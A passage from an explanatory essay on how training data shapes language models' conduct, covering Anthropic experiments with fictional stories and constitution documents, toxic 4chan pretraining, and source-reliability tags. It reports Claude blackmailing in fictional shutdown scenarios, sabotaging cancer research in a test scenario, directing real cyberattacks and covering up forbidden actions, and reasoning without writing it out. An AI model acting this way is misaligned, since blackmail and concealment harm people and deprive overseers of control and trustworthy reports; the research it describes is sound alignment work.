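Anthropic has run similar experiments on much larger models. Kutasov and colleagues investigated why its model Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail in the fictional shutdown scenarios described earlier. They concluded that its safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with no examples of Claude using tools to carry out a task. They think the model falls back on its pretraining in unfamiliar situations, and in pretraining text, an AI threatened with shutdown is usually a character in a thriller.

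If stories about AIs shape a model's behaviour, changing the stories should change the behaviour. Researchers took a model that had only been through pretraining and trained it on 14 million tokens of new fiction in which AIs behaved well, then on ordinary conversations. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained without the fiction, although the stories were not written about blackmail. The best results came from adding documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. A large collection of these documents, with an emphasis on positive stories, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent of trials.

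Some of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries, handling self-criticism or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and narrated its thoughts. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The team does not know whether the psychological content was necessary or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

The way the examples explained good behaviour mattered more than their number. In one experiment, the team trained a model on about 10,000 scenarios very similar to the test, in all of which the assistant refused to do wrong. Misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. The team then generated new answers by prompting the model to think carefully about ethics, and removed that prompt before training. In these answers the assistant tended to discuss its reasons for refusing, and training on them reduced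 misbehaviour to about 3 per cent. The assistant refused in every example in both sets, so the frequency of good actions cannot explain the difference.

The dataset of thoughtful advice to users, described earlier, shows the same thing. Claude wrote each answer and then rewrote it to fit the constitution more closely. The trained model misbehaved about 1 per cent of the time with the rewriting step, compared with 19 per cent without it. A supportive adult who explains why cheating is wrong may likewise teach a child more than one who just doesn't cheat, though none of the mentoring trials compared the two.

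The improvement from the documents survived a later round of reinforcement learning, but the team chose tasks that reward harmless behaviour, which are the least likely to undo it. They do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating. The experiments were mostly on mid-sized and small Claude models, and Anthropic's own data and methods may have affected the results.

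Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, was much less hopeful. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had used the methods from the May experiments on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so if recent Claude models were involved, those methods were not enough to prevent this behaviour.

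The two accounts are compatible. Lindsey was describing alignment training as a whole, and Kutasov and colleagues also saw cases where the effects of training did not spread. When they trained on scenarios that closely resembled the test, the test score improved but results on a broader assessment did not. They found the few kinds of text that worked well by trying many. A developer who adds a small body of good text should not assume that its effect will spread.

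### A use for toxic text

After fine-tuning, the model that Tice and colleagues had pretrained on extra stories about bad AIs surprisingly chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model. They suggest that a behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it clearly, an idea they take from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

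Li and colleagues pretrained several models with 1 billion parameters. They used the same amount of clean web text for each and added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, so that it made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the total. They then gave the models 3,000 prompts from each of two collections designed to draw out offensive replies, and an automatic rater scored the replies for toxicity from 0 to 100. The table shows scores on one of the collections, with and without attempts to make the model more polite.

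| Treatment | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful replies | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Without treatment, the models became more toxic as the share of 4chan rose to 20 per cent, as expected from the larger amount of toxic text in training. Even the model with no 4chan had a toxicity score of 41, because offensive prompts bring out whatever offensive text is in a model's training data. Every treatment worked better on the model trained with 4chan, although the advantage was tiny for fine-tuning on good answers. Steering worked best with about 10 per cent 4chan. Above that, toxicity under steering rose again but stayed below the level of the model trained on clean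 text.

Steering means shifting a model's internal activity, while it writes, along a direction that separates toxic text from other text. A model has more concepts to represent than it has independent directions, so concepts overlap, and pushing against one disturbs others. Li and colleagues measure a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept, from 0 when the two directions are at right angles to 1 when they lie along the same line. In a toy model with 12 patterns and 4 dimensions, a pattern that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and it became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it.

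This explains how bad text could make a model easier to control. The model trained with 4chan text had a clearer representation of toxicity, so weak steering could make it less toxic than the strongly steered clean model, with less damage to its ability to predict ordinary text. Strong steering brought the 4chan model's score down to 2.6, but did more damage to it than to the clean model.

The same mechanism is a problem for anyone relying on a small amount of good text. If rare concepts become entangled with related ones, a model that has seen little good conduct may represent it poorly, and no prompt or later training could then select it cleanly. Li and colleagues studied only toxicity, which often shows in the choice of words. Considerate behaviour has fewer such signs, so the problem might be worse for it.

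Models trained on 4chan data were worse when they got no further treatment. What they learned about abuse helped only when someone then used it to suppress abusive output, so the result isn't evidence that hardship is good for a learner.

### Learning which sources to trust

In the parish magazine example, the label only helped the model predict the kind of ending. A trusted adult does more, because a child learns more readily from that adult than from others. Researchers have tested whether language models also learn more from some sources than from others.

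Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on made-up names for famous people. For example, the data might include a statement that "xyz" stood for Cleopatra and a separate question about what xyz did, with the answer "queen". Each statement began with one of two tags, both meaningless strings of letters. Only statements with the first tag agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data.

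The researchers then trained the model on statements about new names, each marked with one of the tags. This stage included no questions, and all the statements were true. The model then did better in tests on the names introduced with the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 repetitions of the experiment. Since the tags were random, the model must have learned which one was reliable during the first stage.

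This effect was stronger in larger models and weaker when the researchers made the tags less dependable. When a tag was very dependable, the model absorbed false statements from the reliable source more than true ones from the unreliable source. A child may similarly adopt a trusted adult's mistaken ideas about medicine.

However, when asked more directly whom a new name stood for, the model did better on names introduced with a third tag, which it had never seen before, than on names with the reliable tag. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to favour the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they cannot explain this result, and when they combined the two stages of training, the model did better on names with the reliable tag.

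Labels also help a model learn from good text when most of the rest is useless. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and measured how many facts they stored. One eighth of the text described people the models would have to know about. The other seven eighths was junk, describing people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so large that most of them never appeared. Models trained with the junk stored about one twentieth as many useful facts as models trained without it, even though both saw each useful fact 100 times.

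Adding a special marker to the start of every useful biography shrank the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, even though the models were given no explanation of the marker. With 300 repetitions of each useful fact, the markers fully offset the effect of the junk. Without markers, models trained on 1,000 repetitions still did slightly worse than models trained on 100 repetitions with no junk.

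The harm from the junk data depended on how varied it was. Junk that described the same 1,000 people over and over did no harm. This complicates the comparison with a bad environment, since much bad conduct is repetitive. The finding is also about facts like birthdays and employers, and a model may not learn values the same way.

Li and colleagues provide the most direct test of how labels affect conduct. Their comparison included two methods, first proposed in 2023, that label pretraining text by toxicity. One adds a score, and the other adds a sentence stating whether the text is toxic. The label for clean text is then included in the prompt to elicit polite replies. On one collection of prompts, toxicity was between 19 and 22, compared with 41 for a model trained on clean text without labels. On the other, it was between 28 and 30, compared with 31. Labels are therefore less dependable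 in practice than in the invented example.

More recent research suggests that a source can have a distinctive influence without a label. Many developers fine-tune a new model on answers written by an older one. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that Google's Gemini had after this stage, including confusion about the date and blackmail in the fictional shutdown scenario. They traced both mainly to the model that had written the answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts and their answers did not.

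Engels and Nanda do not know which features of the answers carry the trait. One hypothesis is that a teacher model leaves traces in everything it writes, which a similar model can pick up even from text on unrelated subjects. If that is right, the character of whoever writes the good examples matters as well as the examples. As in the work of Tice and colleagues, supplying a better example did more than removing a bad one.

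### A trusted adult and a trusted source

These experiments make it plausible that a source can influence a model far more than its share of the text would suggest. Researchers can measure how much weight a model gives a source by changing the label and leaving everything else alone, whereas the researchers in the German mentoring trial had to assume how much weight a child gave to a mentor.

A boy can go on listening to his grandmother when the whole street contradicts her, because he loves her or wants her approval. Next-word prediction gives a model no such reason to favor a source. In the experiment with made-up names, the reliable tag became influential because statements with that tag helped the model predict other text. In a mostly dishonest collection, the source that best predicts what people do may be a cynical one. A parish magazine that says people return lost money would be a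 poor guide to the other 99,000 stories, and a model might learn to discount its claims about the world. Developers therefore have to supply a preference for the good source through fine-tuning, prompts or the order of training. None of the experiments here tested what happens when the good source is also the less predictive one.

Even where the good text outweighs the rest, the model may have learned to play a role rather than to hold a value. The difference shows when the cue changes. A person who values honesty returns the money whether or not anyone mentions the church. Kutasov and colleagues ran one fictional scenario, about sabotaging cancer research, several times with different names for the AI. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI was called Claude than when it had another name, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. Since the model and the dilemma were the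 same each time, much of the good behaviour depended on the name.

Another sign of this is that, after training on the constitution, the model gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what it thinks itself. The difference remained even when the training included good answers to questions about values, and it was still present in Claude Opus 4.5.

But some of their evidence suggests that the documents affected more than the models' ability to recite them. Across their experimental models, those that recalled the constitution more accurately also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less often. Models with more training on the documents tended to do better on all these measures, so the correlation doesn't prove that knowing the constitution caused the better conduct. Still, learning only a manner of speaking would not explain why the models blackmailed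 less often.

The German researchers dealt with a similar doubt by letting children roll a die where nobody else could see the result. An equivalent test for a model would remove every sign that it is Claude, that it is an assistant or that anybody is checking, and give it something to gain by cheating. Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a worse substitute for such a test. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and researchers increasingly have to look at its internal activity to find out why it did something.
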